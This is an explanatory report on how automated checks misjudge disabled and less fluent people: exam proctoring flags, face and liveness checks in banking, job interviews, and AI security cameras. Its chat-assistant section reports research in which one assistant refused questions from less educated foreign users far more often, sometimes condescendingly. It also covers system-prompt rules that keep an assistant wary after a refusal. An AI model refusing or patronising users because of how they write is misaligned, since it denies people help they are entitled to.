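Another method, called proof of work, doesn't require a phone. The website makes the visitor's computer perform a calculation that takes a few seconds, which matters little for one visit but adds up for a bot making thousands. It needs no approved device and usually no action from the person. An old, cheap computer will take longer, but a delay is much less serious than being refused access. The method doesn't test whether a visitor is human, so it cannot keep out an attacker who is willing to pay for the computing.

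Google currently describes the phone check as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it. People without a phone can still get in if they can see or hear well enough to solve a puzzle. But attackers can also choose the puzzles and use the automation or paid solvers that the phone check is meant to stop. Removing the puzzles would lock out some honest people. An emailed link, or the kind of limited account that May proposed in 2003, would give those people a way in without an approved phone or a puzzle.

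## Exam monitoring and face checks, 2020 to 2026

A student who sits a remotely monitored exam has to comply with a challenge for hours, whereas a CAPTCHA takes a few seconds. Schools and universities widely adopted monitoring software during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they could not hold exams in person. In place of an invigilator, a program on the student's computer checks that the student looks at the screen, stays in view and keeps quiet, and it marks departures from these rules as possible cheating.

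### From an instruction to a flag

Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies*, describe software that can record through the webcam and microphone, log keystrokes, track the mouse and monitor the screen. It raises some flags because a student has broken a rule, for example by opening another program, and others because the student's behaviour is unusual. A flag can lead to an investigation or to discipline. Honest students may have several reasons for not doing as instructed:

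| Instruction | What the software monitors | Honest reasons for not complying |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | Eyes and head, through the webcam | Involuntary eye movement, blindness |
| Sit still and stay in view | Movement, through the webcam | Tics, pain, medication, needing the toilet |
| Stay silent | Sound, through the microphone | Vocal tics, dictating answers |
| Use no other program | The screen and running software | Needing a screen reader or dictation software |
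| Keep your face visible | The face, through the webcam | Facial differences that the software does not recognise |

The disability organisation AAPD points out that many disabled people fall outside typical patterns of eye movement, voice or gait, and that the data behind such tools often include too few of them. A screen reader can cause problems in a monitored exam because it is an extra program and, without headphones, speaks aloud.

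Longer exams make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest student has a 0.2% chance of triggering a flag in any minute. Over three hours, the chance of at least one flag is about 30%. For a student with the same habits who gets 50% more time because of a disability, it is about 42%. Extra time is one of the most common adjustments for disabled students, so they are more likely to be flagged even if their disability doesn't affect how they look or move.

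### Disabled students under suspicion

For *Toward a taxonomy of negative outcomes from the use of AI-driven systems* (2025), Venkatasubramanian, Hardie and Ranalli searched databases of AI failures and found six incidents in which monitoring systems flagged disabled students' behaviour as cheating. Some of the students were autistic and were stimming (making repetitive movements such as rocking or hand-flapping). Others had atypical eye movements or a physical disability that stopped them from sitting still.

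In all these cases the students could have understood the instruction, but they were unable to follow it or could do so only with an effort that would have hurt their performance. If a student's eyes constantly move involuntarily, they will wander from the screen whether or not there are notes on the desk, so a flag for looking away has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that student.

When states moved their bar exams online in 2020, the National Disabled Law Students Association surveyed students about remote monitoring. The students warned that disabled people were more likely to do things that the software flagged or prohibited, such as taking longer toilet breaks or using a screen reader. Many of them had not yet used the system, so their concerns don't show how often it went wrong.

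Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and a joint condition, told Brown and colleagues about taking the law school admission test with software from ProctorU, a monitoring company. The test's organisers had approved breaks for Bergan to use the toilet, eat and take medication. But the remote human proctor refused the breaks and said Bergan had to stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan needed the toilet so badly that they were just clicking through the answers.

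Bergan obeyed, so no one accused them, but they lost much of a section as a result. They also have an eye condition that causes uncontrolled movement, and suspect it will get them flagged in later exams. This had not happened, but the fear alone is a burden for someone about to take a bar exam.

### Who looks at the flags

Companies that sell monitoring software generally reply that it does not accuse anyone, because it marks moments in a recording and a person, usually an instructor, decides whether those moments show cheating.

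A recording only helps if somebody watches it. In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling exams monitored by software alone, and said that schools had been reviewing only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. It is unclear what happened to the other flagged sessions. Instructors may have ignored those flags, in which case nobody was harmed or caught, or some may have treated a flag as proof, as the Michigan agency did with unanswered questionnaires.

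In October 2020, California held its bar exam online with software from ExamSoft, which flagged more than a third of the nearly 9,000 people who took the exam. After human review, the state bar cleared almost all of those flagged and found violations by 47. The review prevented thousands of false accusations, but it also showed that the flags were weak evidence of cheating. If software flags a third of honest people, a flag can at most triple the odds that someone cheated, even if the software never misses a cheater.

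Flags on disabled students are harder to review than these figures suggest. A recording shows that a student kept looking to the left, but it usually doesn't show why. A reviewer who knows about the student's eye condition can dismiss the flag at once, while one who doesn't may find the footage more damning than the flag. The student can prevent this by disclosing the condition beforehand, if they have a diagnosis and are willing to share it, and if the information reaches the reviewer. Bergan had disclosed everything the test required, and the proctor still enforced the general rule.

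There is a decent case for monitored remote exams, since cheating is unfair to honest students and a disabled student may much prefer to work at home with familiar equipment. Neither reason requires flagging every glance. An examiner who approves extra time for a student could also switch off the flags that the student's disability is bound to trigger and rely on the screen recording instead.

### How a liveness check works

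Many exam systems begin by matching the student's face to a photograph, and banks do the same with new customers. Someone can fool face matching by holding up a picture of the right person, so operators often add a liveness check, in which they ask the user to blink, turn their head or move to show that a living person is in front of the camera.

In a typical check, the software chooses an action, such as blinking, displays or speaks the instruction, and tracks the face for a few seconds to see whether the action follows. A printed photograph cannot perform the action, and a recording is unlikely to match it because whoever made the recording did not know which action the software would request, or when. The method is sound as long as the real customer can perform the requested action.

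Acid burns can destroy the eyelids, and facial paralysis can prevent a person from closing an eye or smiling. Scar tissue may keep the face or neck from moving. Blind people can often blink and turn their heads, but they may not be able to see the oval where the face should go or read a code on the screen. If a customer cannot blink, a bank cannot use a blink test to tell them from a photograph, because both would fail every time.

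Passing a check that asks for a blink or a nod is becoming weaker evidence that the real person is present, because face-swapping software can now make a stolen face do both in live video. Partly for this reason, some companies use checks that require no action and instead examine the image for signs of paper, a screen or digital manipulation. A person with paralysed eyelids could pass such a check, but only if the software works on their face.

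Brown and colleagues warn that face recognition may work badly for people with unusual facial bone structure, albinism or tumours, and for people who have had facial surgery. They cite a study in which blind and low-vision people who had never used face recognition apps struggled to take a usable selfie. The US standards agency NIST regularly tests face recognition algorithms, and by 2022 it had found large improvements for women of colour, which suggests that developers can reduce a gap once someone measures it. NIST does not test for differences by disability.

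### A licence photo in Connecticut

*DMV's AI System Says Woman Doesn't Have a Human Face*, by Wilkins, retells a 2025 Wired report about Autumn Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the facial muscles, particularly around the mouth. Gardiner needed a new photograph for her driving licence because she had recently married. Staff at Connecticut's licensing office took one photograph after another, and the state's identity software rejected them all while other customers looked on. She described it as "this machine telling me that I don't have a human face".

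The employees could see Gardiner sitting in front of a camera. They kept taking pictures, although there was little reason to think the next one would be any different. Nobody accused her of fraud or had to guess at her intentions.

Around half a dozen people with facial differences told Wired about similar trouble, including with banking apps. Unlike Gardiner, a customer using an app has no employee present who can see what has gone wrong. To the bank, repeated failed face checks may look just like an impostor trying again.

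### India's blinking requirement

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank to open an account. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that she could not complete the digital identity check because staff insisted that she blink. Blinking is meant to show a remote camera that a living person is present, but the employees who turned Prasun away had met her in person.

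Indian anti-money-laundering law requires banks to verify customers' identities, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). Pragya Prasun and other acid attack survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India in 2024, and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, filed his own petition in 2025. The court decided both on 30 April 2025 in *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others*. The survivors said they had been unable to open bank accounts or buy SIM cards because they could not blink for a "live photograph". Jain said he could not get through the checks without a sighted person's help, and listed obstacles such as reading out text that flashes on a screen and entering one-time passwords within 30 seconds.

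The regulators replied that they had never made blinking compulsory. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, said an official could ask varied questions during a video check to establish that the customer was live. The telecoms department said it had not prescribed blinking as the only method. The securities regulator listed alternatives, including nodding, facial expressions and holding up a one-time password to the camera.

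If that is right, the strict version of the rule came from the companies that ran the checks. This could happen when a regulator requires proof of liveness but leaves the method open, and a company picks one that works for most customers. Its employees then have an app that will not proceed without a blink. The regulators' defence was therefore accurate but of little use to Prasun, since banks were allowed to offer another method but did not have to. Simte (2025) makes the related point in *Access Denied?* that the procedures' designers had not considered disabled users.

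Getting help with the live photograph could cause a blind customer another problem, because the rules allow nobody else in the frame. Jain also asked the court to address banks' rejection of applications when someone was prompting the customer. Banks have good reason to be wary of prompting, since a criminal might be coaching or threatening the person on camera. But a blind customer may need somebody to say "a bit to the left", and a rule meant to detect coercion then treats that ordinary help as a warning sign.

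The court found that the petitioners had a legal right to accessible identity checks, and described digital access as part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. Its orders included the following:

- The central bank must issue guidelines for banks to accept other proof of liveness besides blinking.
- The telecoms department must keep paper-based checks available. It had stopped them in January 2024, then made an exception for disabled customers that March after Prasun complained.
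- Banks and other regulated firms must have their accessibility audited regularly, and must involve blind people in testing new apps and features.
- Forms must record the type and degree of a customer's disability, so that firms can offer suitable help.
- Customers who have passed one firm's check must be able to share the result with others through a central registry.
- A designated officer must have the power to override automated rejections when an accessibility problem prevented verification.

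The last of these addresses the bank's mistake most directly. It gives one person the authority to overrule the software, which Michigan's staff lacked when they applied the logic trees. But it works only if someone recognises that accessibility was the problem. A bank employee can hardly miss a customer's severe facial burns in a branch, but an officer reviewing a list of failed online applications may see only that the customer did not blink.

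Recording disabilities on forms could help, and it would let banks compare rejection rates between groups. But it would also require people to tell a bank about their disabilities, and some will refuse. The registry is attractive because it requires no such disclosure once a customer has passed one check.

These alternatives need not make fraud much easier. A live conversation with unpredictable questions is at least as good as a blink test at stopping someone from using a photograph, though it takes more staff time. Because it requires the customer to hear and speak, the court also ordered options for sign language interpretation and captions.

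### After the judgment

India's securities regulator issued a circular on accessible identity checks in May 2025, according to TaxGuru. In August, the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025). This short notice told banks and other firms to take "appropriate measures" to obey the judgment but did not specify the measures.

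The Reserve Bank of India made a more specific change to its rules that month. The existing text said that officials who run video checks should be able to check for liveness, detect "fraudulent manipulation or suspicious conduct" and act on it. Directly after this, the bank added that the liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Another addition, reproduced by the accountants' institute ICAI, bars anyone from rejecting an application "without application of mind" and requires the officer concerned to record the reasons. Writing down the reasons gives the officer a chance to notice that a failure to blink is weak grounds for rejection.

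The same changes also let banks use face authentication through Aadhaar, India's national identity system. By November 2026 face authentication had become the main point of dispute. Mohanty (2026), in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*, reports that Jain had gone back to court because many blind and low-vision people still could not complete the face check without help from others, which compromised their privacy. On 16 November the court warned the government and the authority that runs Aadhaar that they could be in contempt if they did not provide a detailed response and a fixed timetable. It noted that people need Aadhaar authentication to get pensions, food rations and banking services.

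Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Alternative Verification Methods*, reported in August that a disabled candidate for India's undergraduate medical entrance exam had asked the court for other ways to verify identity. The hearing was due on 21 September. Disabled people in India had won a broad ruling eighteen months earlier, but they still had to litigate over each system separately.

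### Seventy-nine incidents

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues searched eight public databases containing more than 17,700 entries, using disability-related keywords, and identified 79 incidents in which AI systems had harmed disabled people. They sorted the harms into nine categories. The largest, with 37 incidents, was the denial of vital resources such as benefits, jobs and housing. False accusations came second with 14: six of cheating in exams, four of fraud and four of posing a security threat.

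Some of the accusations did not start with a challenge. One security case involved a tool for predicting terrorism that counted autism as a risk factor. The study classifies outcomes, not causes, so it is hard to say how many of the 14 people or groups got into trouble because they could not do what a system required.

Nobody changed the AI system after 22 of the 79 incidents, and the outcome was unclear for another 20. This suggests that publicity alone is an unreliable way to get a system fixed, though it doesn't mean that all the operators knew about the harm and ignored it.

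The databases have large gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that two of the most prominent, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, collect their cases mainly from news and trade media. They miss incidents that never reach the press, such as when a student accepts a lower mark to avoid a hearing, or a customer gives up on a banking app without learning why it refused them. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues expect that 79 is an undercount, because many disabilities are invisible and people with little power are often reluctant to complain.

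Incidents that do enter the AI Incident Database may be uncertain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm as unavoidable. One entry under *People with disabilities* concerns an algorithm that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to detect benefit fraud. The algorithm allegedly targeted disabled people disproportionately, but outsiders could hardly have confirmed this because campaigners were still pressing the department to disclose how it worked.

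A count of incidents is a poor measure of how many people were affected, because a single entry can cover either one student's failed exam or an algorithm that wrongly accuses tens of thousands of claimants.

Some harms appear in research papers but not in the news. The 175 instances that Wang and colleagues collected include comments from study participants. One participant, a deaf streamer, signed the words "middle finger" during a broadcast, and her channel was banned immediately. That would be a very small news story. But Wang and colleagues also counted theoretical scenarios and problems with research prototypes, so their total is not directly comparable to the 79.

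### "Practice active listening"

Video job interviews are a borderline case, because the applicant must answer a series of questions but the employer is judging competence, not honesty. D. K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the financial software company Intuit, applied for a promotion to seasonal manager in spring 2024. Intuit invited her to an interview on a platform made by HireVue, which sells AI-based video interviewing software.

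She asked for captions written by a person. By her account, Intuit declined because the platform had its own subtitles, which turned out not to cover everything. She used her browser's automatic captions instead, but they were full of errors and she had trouble following the questions. Weeks later she learned that she had not got the job. The feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint on her behalf with the federal and Colorado agencies that handle employment discrimination. HireVue disputes the complaint and says Intuit did not use HireVue's AI assessment in this interview, so it is uncertain whether software or a person produced the feedback.

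No one suspected D. K. of fraud or hostility, so her case does not involve an inference of bad intent. But the advice contains a milder version of the same error, because it treats inability as a lack of effort. It makes sense only for someone who could have heard the questions but did not pay enough attention.

D. K. had a similar problem in her first year at Intuit, which used AI software to measure how closely employees followed their scripts on customer calls. Her score was unusually low because, she says, the software did not recognise her deaf accent. A low score could mean that an employee had ignored the script or that the software had not recognised the employee's speech. D. K. says Intuit did not correct the problem and moved her to a role without customer calls.

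## On-screen warnings and refusals by chat assistants, 2024 to 2026

Phones and websites often ask people to make small security decisions, such as approving a login or reporting an email. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with notifications like these for *I'm trying not to get hacked*, a study presented in October 2026. Five had Down syndrome and one was autistic. They were aged 19 to 42, all used phones or tablets regularly, and four brought a supporter such as a parent.

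Each participant signed in to an email account, browsed a picture-sharing website and looked up the temperature in a weather app. During these tasks, they received a request to approve the login by phone, warnings about unsafe websites and downloads, and two emails reporting new logins, one with details that did not match their own. The researchers recorded what participants clicked, what they said and, when possible, where they looked. They then asked participants about each notification.

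One man thought "report not spam", a button for recovering a harmless email, was a statement. He did not understand the yellow banner that Gmail puts on some suspicious emails until his supporter compared it to a traffic light. Another man said that colour made no difference to him, and a third called the yellow banner safe. The researchers still counted four of the seven participants as reading the colours correctly, including the man who needed the traffic light comparison.

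The study did not involve software that judges its users. But a company's records would contain little more than clicks and pauses, and several of these could easily mislead it:

| What the participant did | Why | What a system might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Did not approve his own login until prompted | He did not connect the instructions on the computer with the phone in front of him | An impostor is trying to log in |
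| Clicked a blocked download six times | The warning was slow to appear, so she thought the button was not working | She is determined to get a dangerous file |
| Clicked a link in a flagged email | He had not looked at the warning banner | He saw the warning and ignored it |
| Said that both login emails described his own logins | He had lived in both of the states they named | The unfamiliar login was genuine |
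| Did not press "report not spam" | He took the button for a statement | He agrees that the email is spam |

None of the seven people continued to the unsafe website, but that was poor evidence that they had understood the warning. One woman read the whole warning aloud fluently. When asked what it meant, she could say only that it meant going back to safety. One man always closed such warnings without reading them. A system that treated turning back as proof of understanding would be too quick to infer defiance the next time either of them did something unexpected.

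Seven people are too few to estimate an error rate, the study had no comparison group, and Johnson and colleagues sometimes prompted participants who would otherwise have got stuck. Two of the supporters did not know what the phone's microphone indicator meant either, so some of this confusion is probably widespread.

### Asking again after a refusal

A chat assistant's refusal is also a challenge, because the user is expected to drop the request or change it. Someone who asks again may be looking for a way around the refusal. But the assistant may have misunderstood them, in which case rephrasing the request is sensible. They may also have missed a warning in a long answer, or not know enough English to see what the problem was.

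Suppose 5% of the people an assistant refuses mean harm, and 80% of those ask again. If 40% of innocent fluent speakers also ask again, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a second request raises the probability of bad intent from 5% to about 10%. If 70% of innocent people writing in a second language ask again because the assistant misread them the first time, the ratio is about 1.14, and the probability rises only to about 6%. The more often an assistant wrongly refuses a group of people, the less it can infer about their intent when they ask again.

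### Refusals to less fluent and less educated users

There is some evidence that at least one assistant refused such a group more often. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three language models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, varying the user's education, country and fluency in English, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography.

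| Share of questions refused | No biography | American, less educated | Foreign, highly educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.6% | 1.83% |

Claude refused foreign users with less education about three times as often as it did when given no user biography. Neither trait alone had much effect, and the other two models showed no such increase.

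Some of the refusals implied that the user might be dangerous. When asked what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear bombs" if it had no biography of the user. If the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing. Other refusals treated the user as incapable, for instance by calling a question too technical for someone from a small village. The researchers read through refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

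All three models were also significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography was in non-native English. In a separate comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies that were almost identical except for education and country. Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. Refusals count against these scores, so they account for part of the drop. GPT-4 scored about 95% or more for every user in this comparison. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography than with none, even when the user was a highly educated American, so its drop is poor evidence of a bias against less educated people.

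Real users rarely introduce themselves with a paragraph-long biography. The researchers concede that the biographies they used, most of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. The questions were always in fluent English, so the experiment tested how the models reacted to a description of a person more than how well they understood imperfect English.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the refusal result on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is about answer quality. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but their answers did mirror weaker vocabulary and rhetoric.

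*HealMed* (2026) compared refusals of medical questions across nine languages, but not across levels of English proficiency. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 0.44% of questions overall and 2% in Zulu (eight of 400). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusals this rare leave little room for a large gap between groups, at least on ordinary medical questions. The gap could persist on topics where assistants are still cautious, such as weapons, which are also where a wrong inference about someone's intent matters most.

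### Judging the answer instead of the user

In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety training, making the user's intent less important. It had previously trained its models to decide from a request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call this approach brittle. In their example, OpenAI's o3 refused one wording of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but fully answered another that asked for the same information. A method this sensitive to wording is especially risky for people with limited control over how they come across in English.

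The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. During training, one grading model scores each answer for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. If a detailed answer to a risky question would be dangerous, it gets *s* = 0 and a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that also points the user to professional guidance might get *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the third kind of answer. An answer counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to doing harm, which can be judged without knowing what the user wants.

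To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and asked people to compare their answers to requests about illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, compared with 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. In OpenAI's automated grading, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think its extra failures were probably less severe.

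This approach suits users an assistant is likely to misread, because an honest person whose question looks suspicious still gets something useful and has less reason to ask again. Yuan and colleagues report their results by type of request, not by the user's fluency, so their results don't show whether second-language writers benefited. Under the rules, the model should still refuse even general information it could otherwise give if a user clearly states a wish to do harm. The paper's example is "I want to blow up this building", which an English learner might conceivably write when asking for help enlarging a photograph of a building.

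*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive, which could at least help an honest user see what went wrong.

### How one refusal affects the next request

Claude's system prompts provide direct evidence that a refusal can make an assistant treat later requests more warily. These are the instructions that its developer, Anthropic, gives the model at the start of each chat. Anthropic publishes much of this text in English, on pages with titles in several languages. In the April prompt, in *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic told Claude that after refusing something for reasons of child safety, it must approach every later request in that conversation with "extreme caution". The November prompt, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026),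 still contained the same rule.

The rule applies whether or not the first refusal was correct, so a misunderstanding can affect the rest of the chat. A related instruction forbids Claude from assuming an innocent meaning when a user requests content aimed at a child, for example by treating amorous language as platonic. In many languages, people use endearments with children that sound romantic when translated literally. Claude could refuse to help a grandmother who uses them in a birthday message, then become more suspicious when she tries to explain. The case for the rule is that an adult grooming a child would rely on the same ambiguity, and that helping one does far more harm than refusing a birthday message.

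The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also told Claude not to explain which cues led to a child-safety refusal, because an explanation would help people disguise their next attempt. But an explanation would also help an honest person correct a misunderstanding. Michigan's unemployment agency left claimants in a similar position when it did not tell them what it suspected, though a refused message is far less serious than a fraud finding.

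Under another rule in the September prompt, once Claude has declined to reproduce song lyrics, it should keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The rule implies nothing about the user. The reason for it is presumably copyright, which applies regardless of why the user wants the lyrics.

The November prompt describes a milder response to doubt. When a safeguard flags a question put to Anthropic's Fable, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes flag harmless requests and says they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken flags.

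### When Claude may end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude can do this if a user keeps asking for harmful or abusive content after several refusals. Anthropic added the feature as part of its research into possible distress in the model, not to catch wrongdoers. The reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat and failed. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* adds that Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, and not when people may be about to harm themselves or others.

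The published rule was shorter by June 2026, when Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) allowed Claude to end a chat after a single warning if someone became "abusive or unkind". Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic had dropped this passage from the September prompt. When Willison asked about it, Claude described unpublished instructions to redirect the user several times, give a clear warning that names the problem, and end the chat only if the behaviour continues. Claude's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but this version would be better for people who are slow to understand, because a warning that names the problem gives them something to correct. Someone who does not realise that their English sounds rude may learn little from a general request to be kinder.

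The consequences are also mild. According to Tech.co, the user can immediately start another chat from the same account or edit an earlier message in the old one. Anthropic's prompts govern individual conversations, so they do not show whether a company also counts repeated requests against someone when deciding whether to close their account. A ban based on such a count would be much harder to justify, because it would cut off an honest person who had only been trying to make themselves understood.

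## Spoken warnings from AI security cameras, 2025 to 2026

Several American companies now sell security cameras that detect a person in a car park or yard, describe their clothes aloud in a lifelike synthetic voice and tell them to leave. That person may be a thief, but may also be lost, asleep or waiting for a lift. They can stop the warnings only by leaving, whereas someone misread by a chat assistant can type another message.

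### Verkada's four steps

A customer of the camera maker Verkada starts by drawing an area on the camera's picture. While the alarm is armed, anyone who enters the area or lingers in it can start a series of warnings. Verkada's *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025) gives this example:

| Step | What happens | What the system checks first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voice says that the property is private and asks the person to return in business hours | Someone is in the area, or has lingered there for a set time | Software, using the customer's wording |
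| 2 | The voice describes the person's clothes and tells them to leave before the alarms go off | Motion or loitering continues | Software |
| 3 | The voice gives a final warning and threatens "immediate action" | Motion or loitering continues | Software |
| 4 | An alarm can set off a siren and strobe light, bring in a live operator, call staff or send for the police | Loitering continues | Software raises the alarm, and a human agent can then check the video |

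According to Verkada's *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence*, the first message plays about three seconds after the trigger. Verkada recommends raising the alarm after one minute of loitering, which gives a person less than a minute to understand the message, gather their things and leave. An example in Verkada's announcement allows two minutes.

AI generates the second and third messages, using the earlier ones as context. In Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward*, Verkada vice president Andrew Bowers gave the example "I've already told you we're closed". That message is based only on the facts that a speaker played an earlier message and that someone is still there.

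It is unclear whether a person always checks the video before the police are called. Verkada's announcement says that agents "can" verify the video and then carry out the response the customer has configured. Security Management says the system could notify the police on its own. If a live operator steps in, they also speak through a loudspeaker, so someone who could not hear the automated voice cannot hear the operator either.

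Gradual warnings are still better for most innocent people than an immediate siren. Someone taking a short cut hears a polite reminder and walks on, and no guard or police officer has to confront them. Describing their clothes also makes clear whom the voice is addressing, which most of the radio calls to Iran Air flight 655 did not do. But people who can comply leave after each warning, so people who cannot comply make up a growing share of those who remain.

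### LiveView Technologies and Alarm.com

LiveView Technologies (LVT) makes mobile units with cameras on a 22-foot mast, floodlights, strobes and speakers. According to LVT's *Eliminate Trespassing with Targeted AI Deterrence*, when someone loiters too long or crosses a boundary, the unit automatically describes their clothes and tells them what to do. Staff can also speak through the unit at any time. LVT does not advertise a fixed series of steps like Verkada's.

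Steve Lindsey, an LVT co-founder, said in Government Technology's *Talking Agentic AI Cameras* that the software decides which events to pass to a human, such as an active shooter, and which to handle with sound and lights, such as someone loitering. This is a sensible use of staff time, but a human is then least likely to be watching when someone is merely standing around, which is when an innocent explanation is most likely. Lindsey also said that a human makes the final decision about video evidence, but he was talking about prosecutions, not live warnings.

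Alarm.com sells a similar service to homes and businesses through dealers. By default, its cameras give one warning and stop. According to the *AI Deterrence Overview* from Surety Home, one of those dealers, some newer cameras can give two or three warnings, each firmer than the last, with optional sirens and lights. The next warning plays if the same person stays for another 30 to 45 seconds. If they leave the area and come back, the sequence starts again.

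Alarm.com's spoken warning may threaten to call the police, but the system does not call them. The customer gets a notification and decides what to do, or pays extra for live guards who can call the police. The guards receive a separate report for each warning. If someone did not respond to three warnings, the three reports could look like three pieces of evidence of bad intent, although deafness would explain all of them.

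The camera can also lose track of someone who stands completely still, and may then start again from the first warning. A person who freezes in fear might therefore hear the calm message twice, while someone who paces in confusion gets the siren.

### Whether the warnings deter anyone

No independent trial of these warnings appears to exist. LVT gave Government Technology a video in which two people approach a parking ramp with a blanket, hear a voice describe them and walk away. This is weak evidence, because LVT chose the clip and the two people may have left for another reason. A fair test would switch the voice on and off at random across many nights and compare how many people stayed or did damage.

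Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubted that someone who does not mind a camera would mind "a robot voice yelling at you". His view is also an opinion, and a voice that mentions a person's red hoodie may well be more alarming than a silent camera.

All three companies try to make the voice sound like a live guard. Verkada now varies the voice between events so that people who return do not get used to it, according to its *AI-Powered Deterrence Now in Public Beta with New Capabilities* (2026). LVT says generic recordings fail because people assume nobody is watching. As the public learns that the new voices are also automated, more innocent people may ignore them for the same reason, which would make staying put even weaker evidence of bad intent.

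### Three people who stay

Suppose a deaf woman is waiting for a taxi at a closed car dealership that uses Verkada's sequence with the one-minute alarm. She hears none of the three warnings. If the owner has installed a strobe light, that is the first thing she could notice, but a flashing light does not tell her she is supposed to leave. Otherwise she may not learn that anything is wrong until a guard or police officer arrives. By then the system has treated her as someone who stayed through a final warning.

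A man with dementia who has wandered away from home can hear the camera's warning, but he may not realise that "the person in the backpack" means him. He may look for whoever is speaking, or become frightened and go the wrong way. An order to leave is also little use to someone who does not know where he is. If he walks off and comes back, he may hear a different voice and think a second stranger is shouting at him. He needs someone to come, so the alarm could help him, but only if the person who responds is looking for a lost man and not an intruder.

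A visitor who does not speak English may guess from the tone that he should leave. He may also try to explain himself, since the voice sounds live, but the next message depends on whether he is still there, not on what he says. Verkada offers live translation in ten languages, but Security Today's *Verkada Launches AI-powered Deterrence* describes it as a feature for conversations between a visitor at an intercom and the person who answers, and does not mention translated warnings.

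Sound quality also matters for him and for anyone with partial hearing loss. Alarm.com's guide, *AI Deterrence (AID) Autonomous Audio Response Service*, warns that boosting the volume can distort the speech. An owner who turns up the volume because people are not responding could therefore make the warning harder to understand.

Verkada suggests using the system to stop people from sleeping on a business's property. Some of them may not hear the first message because they are asleep, so their lack of response would not mean they ignored it.

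There appears to be no documented case of one of these cameras misjudging a disabled person. The products are new, and Verkada's warnings entered public testing only in February 2026. Such a case would also be hard to detect. A deaf person may never know the camera spoke, and LVT's activity log records what the unit said and when, but not why someone stayed. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that the error is rare.

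### What a dispatcher learns from an alarm call

American monitoring centres have a common scale for describing burglar alarms to emergency dispatchers. In a draft revision, The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024) defines five levels:

- Level 0: no call to the police.
- Level 1: an alarm with no further information.
- Level 2: a person is present, or very probably present, with "unknown intent".
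- Level 3: a threat to property, such as broken glass.
- Level 4: a threat to life.

Under this scale, a person who merely stays after a warning belongs at level 2, which is a good rule because it does not treat staying as a threat. But a centre can assign level 2 from software analysis alone, without an operator seeing the video. Under the standard, centres should try to confirm the alarm with the customer before they call, which would help if the customer recognises the person.

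In the suggested script for a level 2 call, the operator reports "unknown persons on premises", then gives the address, any weapons or burglar tools (such as a hammer, knife or pipe), any sounds, and whether anyone is on the way. The script has no entry for a possible disability, the person's language or whether they seemed to hear a warning, though an operator could add these details.

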